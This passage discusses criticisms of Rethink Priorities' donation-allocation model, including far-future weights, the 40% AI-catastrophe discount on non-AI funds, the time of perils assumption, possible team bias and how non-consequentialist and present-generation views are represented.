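Clara Torres Latorre, a reader of the launch announcement, suspected that the model would be very sensitive to whether a worldview gives the period after year 500 zero weight or any weight at all. Laura Duffy confirmed this for Rethink Priorities. The neutral worldview gives that period a weight of 0.1. On the March figures, lowering the weight to 0.01 or even a millionth would still leave biosecurity far ahead of GiveWell. Even if the biosecurity fund did no good in the first 500 years, the weight would have to fall below about 2 in 10^28 before GiveWell came first.

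Setting the weight at 0.1 therefore does little to reflect a donor's strong doubts about the distant future. For the choice between GiveWell and biosecurity, the setting effectively either counts the distant future or ignores it. Duffy accepts that people have no good intuition for how much to discount such a long period, and that the right discount probably differs between year 501 and year one million. One improvement under consideration is to discount the estimated benefits year by year as they become more uncertain.

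Duffy's main defence is that the allocation doesn't depend on one worldview. Five of the 14 worldviews, with a combined credence of 0.3, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. A donor who distrusts long-range estimates can also set the later weights to zero in the Donor Compass's advanced mode. This defence works well for methods that give each worldview its own share of the money. It fails for MEC, because a worldview that scores biosecurity at 10^31 outweighs one that ignores the far future at any ordinary credence.

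Vasco Grilo objected that the model treats uncertainty inconsistently, because it includes effects more than 500 years away but leaves out effects on soil animals, which Rethink Priorities considers too uncertain to model. Laing agreed that we are clueless about both and would have left both out. Duffy replied that researchers already have frameworks for estimating the long-run value of preventing extinction, and that people at least agree extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether a given farming reform helps or harms soil animals.

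The reply justifies having some model of extinction risk, but it is less convincing as a defence of the AI fund's estimates, because we can agree that extinction is bad without knowing whether a particular grant makes it less likely. In the published scores, changing the risk profile is enough to turn the AI fund from beneficial to harmful. Whether the fund does good or harm is not much more certain than whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad.

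Duffy also mentions that the model largely adopts the time of perils hypothesis, on which today's high risk is temporary. This assumption favours all three catastrophic-risk funds. Rethink Priorities chose it partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because many people in the field believe it. Duffy would like to add futures in which the risk stays constant or rises and falls repeatedly. That would reduce the funds' enormous scores but probably not change the order of the AI and biosecurity funds, since a shorter future lowers both scores by the same proportion.

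### The 40% discount for AI

At launch, the model reduced the score of every fund outside AI safety by 40% to account for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that undoes a fund's work, or changes the world so much that the work no longer matters. One reader still found it hard to believe that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal welfare projects during rapid AI progress, and asked how Rethink Priorities got that figure.

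Davis answered that it was an approximation, not based on a rigorous model. Davis had informally asked several people who work on AI or on choosing between causes, some of them at AI companies, and combined their answers with personal judgment. A formal survey might improve it. But Davis said that raising the discount to 90% wouldn't send much more money to AI, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear security.

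The walkthrough, which sets the discount at zero, helps to explain this. A 90% discount lowers the biosecurity fund's neutral score from 1.12 × 10^31 to 1.12 × 10^30, still narrowly above the AI fund's 1.10 × 10^30. Under a sceptical worldview, the AI fund's own score is negative, so no discount on other funds can make it attractive.

Treating biosecurity like any other non-AI fund seems wrong. If powerful AI makes it easier to engineer a pathogen, defences against pathogens become more valuable. Davis thought that future versions of the model might give biosecurity and nuclear security a different discount for reasons like this. In the later version, according to Rethink Priorities, each fund has its own multiplier for the effects of transformative AI, and the multiplier can be above 1 if AI is likely to make the fund's work more effective. The model separately accounts for the chance that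 extinction cuts the work short.

### Whose worldviews?

Laing's biggest concern was that the researchers who built the model could unintentionally bias its results, because they had perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions to make. Laing asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the researchers' interests based on their earlier work, and concluded that half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none had a special interest in global health.

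Davis replied that the researchers on Laing's list were not the main contributors, and that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health research. Davis thinks that no organization in effective altruism, including Rethink Priorities, is unbiased on this question, and that publishing the assumptions is the best protection. Some people in animal welfare and some in global health had complained that the team favoured the other two cause areas, while some who work on catastrophic risks thought it too friendly to animals. Davis asked critics to identify specific inputs that looked wrong.

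That request is fair for inputs that are easy to interpret, such as the moral weight of a chicken, but it is harder to meet for AI and biosecurity. A critic would need to know the model's probability that an AI safety grant will backfire and the share of extinction risk it assigns to each cause, and then have better estimates of both. Publishing the numbers lets critics challenge them, but there is little evidence they can use. Rethink Priorities is also preparing a detailed analysis of how sensitive the allocation is to its inputs, which would show whether the disagreement matters.

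Other readers objected that the model left out their moral views. One had a much lower credence in consequentialism than the model's 0.6 and preferred W. D. Ross's theory that we have several basic duties, which can conflict. The later version still leaves out virtue ethics. Rethink Priorities describes its non-consequentialist worldviews as proxies for what such theories would recommend, because the model has to reduce every option to a single number.

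The original discount factors especially ill-suited a funder torn between longtermism and the present-generation view. Someone who counts only people alive now should give full weight to a 20-year-old's life 50 years from now and none to a child born next year. A discount that depends only on the time period can't do that, because both people may be alive in the same year. Duffy acknowledged that the discounts didn't separate such views well from doubts about predicting the future.

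The later version gives separate moral weights to years of life saved and years lived by people born later. It also has separate factors for effects that fade over time and effects whose direction nobody can predict. A present-generation donor can now set the weight on people born later to zero and still count the next 50 years in full.
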